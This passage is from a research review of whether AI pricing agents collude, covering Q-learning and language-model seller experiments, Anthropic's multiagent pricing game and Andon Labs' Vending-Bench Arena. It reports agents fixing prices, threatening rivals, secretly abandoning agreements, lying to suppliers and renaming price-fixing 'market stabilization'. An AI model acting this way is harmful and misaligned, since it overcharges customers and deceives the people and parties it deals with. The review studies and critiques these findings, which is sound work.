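If retaliation was too weak to deter the GPT-4 sellers from cutting prices, they may have kept prices high because they expected a cut to start a price war. That expectation can persist indefinitely, because a seller that never cuts its price never finds out what would happen if it did.

Tran and Yu produced a clear case of this by training a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices. They trained one version against a rival that always copied its last price, and it learned to keep its price high because any cut would be matched. When they paired this version with a copy of itself, both sellers charged twice their cost, and neither responded when the other cut its price. Either could have raised its profit by undercutting, but both kept their prices high even though cuts were no longer matched.

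They trained another version against a rival that often undercut it, and it learned to match price cuts. When paired with a copy of itself, this version also charged twice its cost and earned practically the same profits. But a forced 10 percent price cut now lost money in four of nine repetitions of the training. Nobody could have told the two pairs apart from their prices and profits, and an equation like Fish and colleagues' would not have helped, because the prices hardly moved.

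These two pairs separate the two parts of tacit collusion, the expectation of punishment and the punishment itself. When sellers expect punishment but none would follow, the high price lasts until one of them, or a new seller, tries a lower price and sees that it goes unpunished.

Habits picked up from training text are another possible cause. GPT-4's notes contain a lot of standard business advice, some of it useless in this market. One seller planned to "coordinate with the production team" about lowering costs, although it had no production team and its costs were fixed. Advice to protect margins and avoid price wars is just as common in business writing, and a model could follow it without any view about its rival. Fish and colleagues suggest that models might even absorb collusive pricing from published antitrust cases and from papers like their own. They can't test this, because nobody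 can yet reliably trace a model's behaviour to particular documents.

Tests that changed the currency support the same conclusion. Tran and Yu gave seven open-weight model set-ups the same market with all prices multiplied by ten. Once prices are converted back to the original scale, every equilibrium, competitive or collusive, should be the same as before, but six of the seven set-ups charged a different price. Qwen3-8B charged $2.31 when a unit cost $1, and the equivalent of $1.92 when a unit cost $10. A seller whose markup depends on the size of the numbers isn't calculating what its rival will do.

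Caution may explain some of the difference between the two wordings. A seller told not to undermine profitability has a reason to keep a price that already earns well, since undercutting might reduce its profit. This would fit the stickier prices under the profit wording. It would also help explain why some runs stayed above the monopoly price, where a seller could have gained a lot by cutting.

Or the sellers might start high, because the query mentions a maximum price of more than twice the monopoly level, and then lower their prices too slowly. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports an experiment that counts against this explanation. The sellers used a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, kept no notes, and started from a first round with both prices within 5 cents of the competitive price. The experiment still found what the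 paper calls tacit collusion over 300 periods.

None of these habits requires a seller to know its rival's price, but Bichler and colleagues found that knowing it matters a great deal. They started from a copy of Fish and colleagues' design and changed one feature at a time. Whether the model named one price or gave probabilities for several made little difference. Prices fell most when they hid the rival's price or replaced the period-by-period history with a summary. They ran each version only five times, and results varied widely between runs, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain.

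The models' written reasoning changed with what they could see. When sellers had a full history that included the rival's prices, 96 to 99 percent of their written plans discussed the rival, including plans to anchor prices, avoid price wars and recover after a period of low prices. When they had only summaries that left out the rival's prices, 3 to 6 percent did. Fixed habits alone don't explain this difference, or why sellers that could see each other's prices also kept their own well above cost in the market where undercutting is most tempting because the cheaper seller gets every customer.

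Either punishment or copying would explain why hiding a rival's last price makes a difference. A seller that can't see the price can't respond to a cut, and it has no number to copy. Language models tend to stay close to numbers in their prompts. When Tran and Yu added an unexplained "reference price" to the instructions of their trained sellers, most of them opened at that price. Two sellers that each stay near the other's last price can keep prices high for a long time.

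Forcing one seller to cut its price can show whether its rival responds, but not whether the rival is merely copying the cut or intends to punish it. The intention doesn't affect deterrence, because the seller that cuts loses the same amount either way, but it does help predict what the rival would do in other situations. A rival that understands punishment could respond more harshly if mild retaliation failed, whereas one that copies would follow the other seller down to the competitive price and stay there.

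## Unlike agents, more sellers, new rivals and changed instructions

Most of the sellers discussed so far competed against a copy of themselves. Premise 3 is that high prices survive when sellers differ and when there are more of them. Two sets of experiments with language models test this in the standard market, and their results appear to disagree. Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile, while *Who Leads and Who Collects* finds that mixing models doesn't by itself reduce collusion.

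### Unequal patience and unequal data

Keppo and colleagues assume in their model that sellers price competitively forever after a price cut. Under this assumption, as explained earlier, the less patient seller limits how high the joint price can go.

The model treats poor data in a similar way. If the rival notices a cut only with probability ρ, a seller leaves its price alone when

δ ≥ G / (G + ρ × L)

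where G is the one-period gain from cutting and L is the profit lost in each period of punishment. With the standard duopoly's figures at the monopoly price, 0.0742 and 0.1146, the threshold is 0.39 if the rival always notices and 0.56 if it notices half the time. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 would be deterred even if its rival noticed only one cut in 29. So in theory a patient seller needs very little surveillance to behave, but it does need some.

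Keppo and colleagues ran their experiments with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They told each seller its discount factor, which was 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for an impatient one. Each condition had ten runs. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

| The two sellers | Average price | Rise over competitive price |
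|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| One can't see the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| 32-billion and 14-billion versions | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and trained Q-learning seller | 1.51 (lower of the two prices) | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learning seller that is still learning | 1.58 (lower of the two prices) | 8% |

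Unequal patience roughly halved the price rise. Taken literally, the model predicts no rise at all in this case, because a seller that ignores the future would undercut any price above 1.47. Price leadership can explain most of the remaining rise. If the patient seller knows that its rival will always charge whatever earns most in the current period, it can earn more by raising its price, because the rival will also raise its price, though by less. By the demand formula, the patient seller does best at about 1.64, and its rival's best reply is about 1.54. These prices average 8 percent above the competitive price, without either seller threatening the other. In a typical run, the patient seller charged 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60.

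When one seller couldn't see its rival's prices, it stayed at 1.60 in a typical run, while the better-informed seller settled at 1.55 and took the larger share of customers. This fits the theory, but the uninformed seller could have inferred its rival's price cuts from its own sales. Demand in this market is steady, so if both sellers charged 1.80 and one cut to 1.60, the other's sales would fall by a third. Calzolari and colleagues' Q-learning sellers, which saw only a market price, learned to use that kind of clue, but the language model evidently didn't.

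Keppo and colleagues repeated these tests with GPT-5-mini, running each five times. Two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, far above the monopoly price of 1.92. The average fell to 2.00 when one seller was impatient and to 2.09 when one lacked its rival's prices, which Keppo and colleagues count as weaker collusion. But the lower prices raised the sellers' profits, because the matched sellers had priced too far above the monopoly level. By the demand formula, the profit gain was only about 0.14 for the matched sellers, compared with about 0.96 when one seller was impatient and about 0.83 when one lacked its rival's prices.

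The Q-learning pairings are hard to interpret. Keppo and colleagues argue that a Q-learning seller can't recognize a language model's attempts to cooperate through its prices. The Q-learning seller may also have been poorly trained. At the rate they state, its exploration faded a thousand times faster than in Calvano and colleagues' main runs, so it would have made about 250 random choices in its entire training, compared with 3,375 cells in the standard table.

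### Three, four and five sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient copies of the same model. They report that the price rise grew to 36 percent with three sellers, then fell to 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. But they measured every rise from 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. Extra sellers lower the competitive price, so this comparison understates the overcharge. The table below recalculates the overcharge from the demand formula.

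| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Observed price | Rise over competitive price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | 0.36 |

The last row gives conservative estimates, because 1.51 is the lowest of the five prices at the end of each run and the profit gain assumes that all five sellers charged it. The sellers never settled within 1,000 periods. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion did not emerge, but the sellers' customers still paid at least 15 percent too much.

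Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price, $2.00. That may be a coincidence, since several copies of one model could easily converge on a round number. Adding sellers beyond three lowered the profit gain, and with four it was almost the same as for Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning sellers (0.56).

### Sellers running different models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* used four sellers throughout and varied which models ran them. The models were the cheapest on offer from Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI, with reasoning set as low as each provider allowed. The sellers' instructions were a shortened form of Fish and colleagues' profit wording. There were four uniform markets, six with two sellers from each of two models, and one with a seller from each model. Each of these eleven compositions had 20 runs of 200 periods. The uniform markets ended like this:

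| Model | Average opening price in all markets | Final price in uniform market | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.50 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.00 | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2.74 | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.87 | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5 nano had the lowest profit gain and the highest price. Its sellers' prices stayed close together but never settled, and they were mostly far above the monopoly price of 2.05, so some customers bought nothing. In four of the Gemini runs, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the sellers described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A regulator looking at profits would have cleared these markets, although customers would have been better off paying a cartel's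 monopoly price.

The models differ too much for "language models collude" to be a good summary. In every run of every market, Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude at exactly 2.50, before either had seen a rival's price. Part of the final price therefore probably comes from tendencies unrelated to the other sellers.

Profit gains averaged 0.31 in markets that mixed models and 0.40 in uniform markets, a difference that could easily be chance. But the mixed markets varied widely, and profits and prices often moved in opposite directions. In the next table, "expected" means the average of the uniform markets of the models involved. The expected prices were calculated for this report from the uniform results.

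| Models in the market | Price | Expected price | Profit gain | Expected profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 2.10 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 1.90 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 1.71 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 2.46 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | 2.27 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | 2.07 | −0.11 | 0.04 |
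| All four | 1.41 | 2.08 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

*Who Leads and Who Collects* concludes that adding Gemini makes a market more collusive, because Gemini starts with a high price and the other sellers stop adjusting before the price has come all the way down. The profit gains seem to support this, although the results for individual mixtures are weak. Only the market with all four models differs clearly from its expected profit gain, and only on one of the two tests used. But the average price was at or below the expected price in all seven mixtures. Markets with both Gemini and Claude earned more than Gemini-only markets largely because only one of their runs got stuck at an extremely high price, compared with four of the Gemini-only runs. They earned more than Claude-only markets because their average price was higher and closer to the monopoly price (2.08, compared with 1.91).

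Two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices from settling in most markets. Prices settled in 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them.

Other sellers profited more than the ones that raised the price. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini's sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek's charged 1.79. That six-cent difference shifted profit from Gemini's sellers to DeepSeek's, by more than a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. With all four in one market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. An authority that punished the firm whose program led the price up would therefore be punishing the one that gained least among the three that profited.

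This also matters for premise 2. When a rival undercut a Gemini seller after period 30, the seller lowered its own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time. For Claude sellers, the figure was 18 percent. A follower could stay a few cents below its rivals indefinitely without consequence. Most of these undercuts were probably small, so the sellers might still have reacted to a big one, but the results show little sign of the punishment that tacit collusion requires.

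### How far the two studies conflict

Keppo and colleagues mostly varied the goals or data given to one model, while *Who Leads and Who Collects* varied the models and kept the goal and data the same. Their results agree where the designs are most similar, since pairing the large and small versions of DeepSeek-R1 barely changed the price. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, a January 2026 study of quantity-setting sellers by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found that pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as matched pairs.

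The two studies also judge stability differently. Keppo and colleagues count their four sellers as settled even though prices kept moving between about 1.58 and 1.65. *Who Leads and Who Collects* allows price changes in no more than five of the last 50 periods, and those sellers would probably have failed that test.

They do conflict on who profits from leading. In Keppo and colleagues' example of unequal model sizes, the larger model led the price up, then settled at 1.75, just below its follower's 1.80. By the demand formula, it earned about 15 percent more than the follower, whereas Gemini earned less than its followers. The Keppo example is a single typical run, so it is weak evidence.

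Premise 3 holds only in a weaker form. Giving the agents different goals removed at least half of the overcharge in the DeepSeek-R1 markets, and so did giving them different data. Using different models alone often didn't, and even in the market with four models, the price stayed slightly above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues recommend that authorities encourage a variety of algorithms. That might help customers on average, but a regulator would need to know which algorithms it was mixing.

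### Replacing one seller

Firms also update their software at different times. In the preliminary paper *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) tested what happens when only one of two Q-learning sellers starts learning again. The sellers first learned together until their pricing rules settled. Courthoud then froze one seller's rule, reset the other's exploration to its starting level and let it learn again against the frozen rival.

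The retrained seller found a rule that earned more than the collusive one. The new rule was more complicated than a permanent price cut, because the frozen rival still punished simple undercutting. When the frozen rival instead always charged the competitive price, retraining did not increase the seller's profit.

Courthoud plots the retrained seller's gain but doesn't state a figure. Calvano and colleagues calculated that their sellers' profits were on average only 0.2 percent below what a best response would earn, so a retrained seller would have little to gain. Courthoud's sellers chose from five prices instead of 15, and may have learned worse rules because the choices were so coarse.

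Still, the test identifies a weakness. Late in training, a seller tries only isolated price cuts, and its rival's response makes those unprofitable. A seller that starts learning again tries long sequences of unusual prices and can discover gaps in the rival's pricing rule. Courthoud argues that the sellers collude only because they stop exploring at the same time. If so, staggered software updates should disturb the collusion, as den Boer and colleagues suspected. The test can't show where prices would end up, since a real rival losing money would eventually relearn too, and the two might collude again.

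Courthoud proposes the same idea as a way to detect collusion. Records of a seller's own recent exploration contain clues about how its rival reacts, so an authority could train a copy of the program on them and see whether the copy prices differently. In the simulations, the copies of colluding sellers chose lower prices, but their profits weren't significantly higher in the standard set-up, so this easier version of the test is less convincing than full retraining.

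### People in the same market

These results don't show whether programs are worse than the people they replace. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, studied both in one simple market. Sixty simulated customers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller if its price was no more than 4, which made 4 the monopoly price. Production was free and sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, so Werner took 1 as the competitive price.

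Human participants played three games lasting 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with new opponents in each game and no way to communicate. The programs were Q-learning sellers that had trained against each other. For markets with both people and programs, Werner chose the most successful rule from a large set of simulations and stopped it from learning further. The rule charged 4 as long as everyone did, dropped to 1 after any deviation, and returned to 4 only after a round when everyone charged 1.

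| Sellers | Average price, two sellers | Average price, three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People, first game | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| People, third game | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| People, all games | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One program, the rest people | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two programs, one person | – | 2.48 |
| Programs only | 3.97 | 2.26 |

Two programs kept the price far higher than two people did. With three sellers, the programs did no better than people who had some practice. Adding a third seller lowered the price by 1.71 among programs but by only 0.44 among experienced people, so the programs' collusion was more sensitive to the number of sellers.

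The people needed much less practice than the programs. They played 53 rounds, while each program in the two-seller market would make around 100 million random choices as it explored. Even so, people who had never spoken to each other got more than halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Evidently people can also collude tacitly in a small, simple market, contrary to what the law has assumed.

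The price in the table was lowest when one program competed with two people, probably because of the program's rule. Once any seller had deviated, the program charged 1 until all three sellers charged 1 in the same round, and two people who didn't know the rule might take a long time to do that by chance. Against a single person, the same program did about as well as another person would have.

Werner found related problems among programs that had trained in groups of three. Many of the best ones punished a price cut over several rounds, but 81 percent of those longer punishments followed a pattern that appeared only once. These patterns were specific to the rivals the program had trained against, so they would be of little use in another market.

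### What it takes to bring prices down

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and then tried three remedies. Even before the remedies, pricing was less collusive than with GPT-4. With the profit wording, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting wording, the average price was below the competitive level.

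The first remedy, a warning in the instructions, reduced the overcharge but did not remove it. The second subtracted expected damages, which grew with the overcharge, from the sellers' payoffs. This brought prices with the profit wording close to the competitive level, and the difference between the two wordings was no longer statistically significant. The third added an active extra seller, which Garra calls a random entrant. This had the strongest effect and pushed prices below the competitive level for a market with such an entrant.

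Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues similarly found that, among sellers that set quantities, prohibiting collusion only in the instructions didn't reduce it, but enforcing sanctions through an outside mechanism did.

Keppo and colleagues got a very different result when they simply told GPT-5-mini not to collude. With two patient sellers, the price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. By the demand formula, each seller then earned about a tenth of what it would have earned under ordinary competition. No firm would willingly use such an instruction, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that an authority could check whether firms did. GPT-5-mini also charged 1.05 when told to care only about current profit, although 1.47 would have earned far more. The drop may therefore reflect a tendency to swing between extremes more than an understanding of collusion.

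Another obvious remedy is to restrict what a program can see. Harrington suggested in 2018 that, in a market as simple as the simulated ones, the law could prohibit programs that base their prices on a rival's past prices. Courthoud tried this with Q-learning sellers that remembered only their own last price. Their prices still ended up closer to the monopoly price than to the competitive one. When Courthoud forced a seller to cut its price, the rival didn't react, but the seller that had cut in effect punished itself by going even lower in the next period and losing money.

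This happens because the value the seller's table records for a price cut depends partly on the seller's next price. If that price is a bad one, the table undervalues the cut. The seller would have to try two good cuts in a row to discover this, and by the end of training it almost never experiments twice in a row. The high price passes the usual forced-cut test even though no rival is enforcing it and it is only a learning artefact. Hiding rivals' prices worked better on language models in Bichler and colleagues' experiments, where it was one of the changes that lowered prices most.

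Changing a sentence in the language models' instructions can remove much of their tendency to overcharge, or lead them to set prices far too low. This is hard to reconcile with a settled aim of keeping prices up whatever the owner says. Where a warning failed, the sellers still had their original instruction to maximise profit, and they responded when high prices stopped being profitable. One would expect this from a seller that overcharged because it thought its owner wanted the money.

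The same explanation also shows why the overcharge is hard to remove in practice. The owner who writes the instructions benefits from the high price. The remedies that worked without the owner's cooperation needed somebody outside the market to impose damages or bring in another seller. Q-learning sellers have no instructions to rewrite, so an authority would have to change the payoffs, the competitors or the learning method.

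## Whether more capable models collude more, and what talking adds

Premise 4 is that coordination grows, or at least persists, as agents become more capable. But PYMNTS reported that better pricing algorithms often compete harder. Evidence about sellers that can communicate with their rivals should be kept separate from evidence about sellers that can't, because a seller that can send messages can simply propose a high price, while one that can't has to find a high price and defend it through its own pricing.

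### Capability without a channel

In *Collusion by Mistake* (2024), Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov tested whether more capable learning programs collude more. When they let Q-learning sellers explore more thoroughly, the sellers competed harder, and some more sophisticated algorithms took advantage of rivals that had drifted into high prices. They argue that better algorithms may solve the problem in some situations. Han's results fit this view, since the networks that learned from a random sample of past periods ended up close to the competitive price.

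In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, by contrast, longer exploration produced more punishing equilibria. The two results are compatible because better learning removes high prices that result from a mistake but can strengthen those sustained by deterrence.

When language models set prices without communicating, collusion does not steadily rise or fall as the models become more capable. Given the same wording about profit, GPT-4 came closer to the monopoly profit than GPT-5.2 did two years later. Garra's DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers also overcharged less than GPT-4 did.

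Newer models may still be getting better at deterrence, since only GPT-5.2 fully matched a forced price cut in Tran and Yu's experiments. But this evidence comes from one model, and any improvement hasn't yet led to higher profits.

### Anthropic's pricing game

The most recent result on agents that don't communicate comes from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, an August 2026 post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete by setting prices. All paid the same wholesale price, and each pursued its own profit.

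Anthropic first gave the agents a private channel, and they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all paid 10 wholesale, so "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on price floors. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, but the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny using a public board that listed each agent's price. Anthropic also counts this as collusion.

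The first result is clear enough because the agents wrote down their agreement. The second is much harder to assess because Anthropic doesn't say how many games it ran, which models played, what prices they reached or what the competitive price would have been. Without those prices, readers can't tell whether customers overpaid.

Suppose the goods were identical, each unit cost 10.00, and customers always bought from the cheapest seller. If three sellers all charge 10.02, each earns an average of two thirds of a penny per customer in the market. A seller that drops to 10.01 takes every customer and earns a full penny on each, so it will undercut. If all three charge 10.01, nobody undercuts, because dropping to 10.00 would earn nothing. The competitive price is therefore 10.00 or 10.01, and all the sellers charge it. Fierce competition in this market would make prices match to the penny, as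 would a cartel charging 15.

The agent's remark about niches suggests that the goods may have differed. If they did, the competitive price would be further above 10, and calculating it would require the demand formula.

If the matched prices were in fact high, the result would be remarkable for the larger groups. For two sellers of identical goods, the discount factor has to be at least 1/2 to deter a price cut. With more sellers, each has a smaller share of the monopoly profit to lose, so for n sellers the condition becomes

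δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. Keppo and colleagues' silent sellers stopped settling on a price at all when there were five of them. Anthropic doesn't report its results by number of sellers, so its game can't show whether newer models have overcome this.

Anthropic attributes the matching to conformity. Agents that run on the same model in a similar situation tend to do the same thing, even when they have many options. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. Agents this similar could easily post the same price without any of them having a strategy towards the others.

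But conformity does not favour high prices in particular. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which wrecked their rewards.

Another experiment in the same post is closer to a market in which sellers don't communicate. Agents had to get jobs through a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each would presumably have done better if all had held back, just as sellers do better if none undercuts. Instead, they sent the system automatic requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and 117 jobs were accepted. Whatever the sellers in the pricing game were doing, agents like these do not hold back in every setting where they can't communicate.

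Capability may matter more when agents can talk. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, and split the facts among them so that the evidence they all had favoured the wrong one. To choose correctly, the agents had to volunteer what only they knew and believe one another. Groups running Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, chose correctly in about 85 percent of cases. Groups running the other models did so in 17 to 36 percent, although a single agent given all the facts was nearly always right. Members of a cartel also need to pool information, so a model that is good at this might be better at running one. But the experiment did not test whether a model would be inclined to use the skill that way.

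### Auctions with a chat channel

To measure what talking adds, a researcher has to run the same market with and without it. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* comes closest to making this comparison. In a double auction, buyers compete with other buyers and sellers compete with other sellers. In controlled experiments, sellers that could communicate directly were more inclined to collude. Their inclination also varied by model and changed with oversight and with urgency from authority figures.

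*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* compares many more models. Each game had three buyers and three sellers, all language models, and lasted eight rounds. In each round the agents submitted sealed bids and asks, and each matched buyer and seller traded at the midpoint of their bid and ask. Agents could also send private messages to any buyer or seller who accepted them. Their instructions didn't suggest a purpose for the messages, and sending them was optional.

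Under this rule, a price floor raises the trade price by only half as much as it raises the ask. If a buyer bids 93 and a seller asks 50, they trade at 71.50. If the sellers agree to ask at least 70, the ask rises by 20 and the price rises by 10, to 81.50. As sellers, models from every major developer still proposed minimum asks, and some arranged to take turns winning.

A separate model, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and gave the conduct an "illegality score" out of 10. The table pairs models from the same developer and shows how often each model's conduct scored 7 or more.

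| Developer | Newer or larger model | Share of games | Older or smaller model | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 | 75% | Grok 3 Beta | 19% |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 71% | V3 | 26% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 51% | GPT-4o | 23% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 36% | Claude Sonnet 4 | 32% |

In the first three pairs, only the model on the left reasons at length before it answers. The large gaps in these pairs are the best evidence that more capable models collude more when they can talk. But collusion doesn't rise steadily with capability. The small reasoning model o4-mini scored 62 percent, more than o3, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 39 percent.

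Several features of the design weaken the comparison. The score measures what agents wrote, not what customers paid, so a model that spells out its plans will score higher than one that does the same thing without stating them. The model used as the judge was also one of the models being compared. The instructions told every agent that it was "solely" an execution algorithm, with risk checks handled elsewhere. A more capable model may follow that instruction more faithfully and therefore leave questions of legality to others. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* proposes adding a firm rule against coordinating prices, which would help to show whether agents collude because they are following instructions or because they are inclined to.

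In some games, agents on the same side could not message each other, so sellers could write only to buyers. The four examples from these games, which the judge scored 9 or 10, are all deals between one seller and one buyer. Claude Opus 4, for instance, arranged to ask 40 while the buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. Such a deal bypasses the auction, and rivals may have grounds to complain, but sellers and buyers ordinarily agree on prices with each other. In one of the four cases, DeepSeek V3 was selling below its rivals' price floors, and in another, DeepSeek R1 told its buyer that the plan was to undercut the others, yet the judge scored both as collusion. None of the four shows sellers keeping their asking prices up when they could not message each other.

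### Vending machines that email each other

The longest series of comparisons comes from Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run simulated businesses. In its Vending-Bench test, a model starts with $500, runs one vending machine for a simulated year, and is scored on the money it has left at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They deal with suppliers and customers and can email each other.

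Reported collusion by Claude models rose and fell across releases in 2026. In February, Opus 4.6 fixed prices with its competitors, and the price of bottled water rose to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also formed cartels. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported a regression in June, and in July the next model, Opus 5, proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 5.5 had considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

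Newer models therefore don't necessarily collude more, and neither do models that are better at business, as measured by how much they earn when they run a vending machine alone. The balances used for this ranking come from the September post and the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*.

| Model | Average balance alone | Conduct in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | No collusion in four games |
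| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Cartels in all six games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Formed cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | No collusion in four games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor, then undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times |

The models that earned the most and the least in the table both stayed out of cartels. GPT-6 Sol earned 50% more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and colluded less. The most likely explanation is that developers train these models differently from one release to the next, and that this training affects a model's willingness to fix prices more than its skill does. If so, trends across past generations will not help much in predicting whether later models will collude.

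Good conduct in one respect did not carry over to others. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 all lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its old supplier's prices were about 21% lower than they really were.

A cartel takes at least two members, so a model's record also depends on its opponents. In the five Arena games with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations and GPT-5.5 never did. Without Fable 5, Opus 4.8 might not have fixed prices in any of the five games. None of the three models in the September games colluded, so those games don't show what Opus 5.5 would do if Opus 5 wrote to it every week, although about thirty refusals are a good sign.

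Five games were too few to give firm numbers, so Andon Labs did 24 more runs of an internal business simulation. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents. Suppose every email had the same small chance of leading to a cartel, and that Opus 4.8's volume of email produced one in a third of runs. Six times the volume would then produce a cartel in

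1 − (2/3)⁶ ≈ 91%

of runs, which is more than Fable 5's 75 percent. So the amount of messaging could by itself account for the difference in cartels. Andon Labs replies that it doesn't explain everything, because the share of emails devoted to coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable 5. That seems right about the emails. It still doesn't show that Fable 5 would overcharge more than Opus 4.8 in a market with no email.

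None of these Arena posts describes a version without email, so the Arena can't show how much talking adds to the price. It does show agents using email to agree on prices, make threats and divide up products. In one run, Opus 4.8 agreed to a proposal and raised its core drinks prices by about 34 percent. Silent GPT-4 sellers apparently never taught each other that a price cut would be costly, but Opus 4.8 told a competitor directly, warning that Opus and a third seller had "far deeper reserves" and would outlast the competitor in a price war. Dividing up products is hard to negotiate through prices alone.

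The instructions also make the results harder to interpret. *Andon Labs*, a web page on the organisation's part in Anthropic's safety testing, reports that the Arena prompt threatened underperforming agents with shutdown, and no control shows how the same models behave without that threat. The models also often realised that they were in a simulation. Opus 4.8 checked whether the simulated rules forbade price coordination, decided that they didn't, and went ahead. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered passing it off as "market stabilization". Greater capability evidently helps models recognise collusion. Recognising it sometimes stopped them from colluding, but sometimes they only changed what they called the plan.

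### Eleven broken truces

Opus 5 joined the most cartels and also broke the most truces. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 across all its runs, against two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 but didn't tell it for a week, during which both of Kimi's rivals undercut it.

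Inc. Russia describes the first cartel in these games, which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed. Bottles of water cost $1.50 wholesale, and Sol persuaded the others not to sell below $2.15. Sol then charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched Sol's price the next day. Sol complained to the game's management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified.

Such agreements are fragile because matching a rival's one-cent price cut a day late does almost nothing to deter it. Andon Labs notes that customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest option. Three sellers that split the market at $2.15 each earn a third of the 65-cent profit, or about 22 cents per customer. A seller alone at $2.14 earns 64 cents per customer. If its rivals match that price the next day and everyone stays there, it earns a third of a cent less per customer than under the agreement. It would take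 127 days for those losses to cancel the gain from the first day.

A real price war would deter such a cut. If all three sellers dropped to cost in response, each would lose 22 cents per customer, and two days would cancel the gain from the cut. Opus 4.8 threatened this kind of price war, so it matters whether an agent carries out its threats. Talk makes threats easy to issue, but it also lets an agent easily promise one price and charge another.

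Greater capability seems to have brought both more collusion and more betrayal in Opus 5's case, but the count of 11 broken truces can't establish a tendency. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in every game, so it had many truces to break. Without knowing how many truces each model made, we can't tell whether Opus 5 broke a larger share of them.

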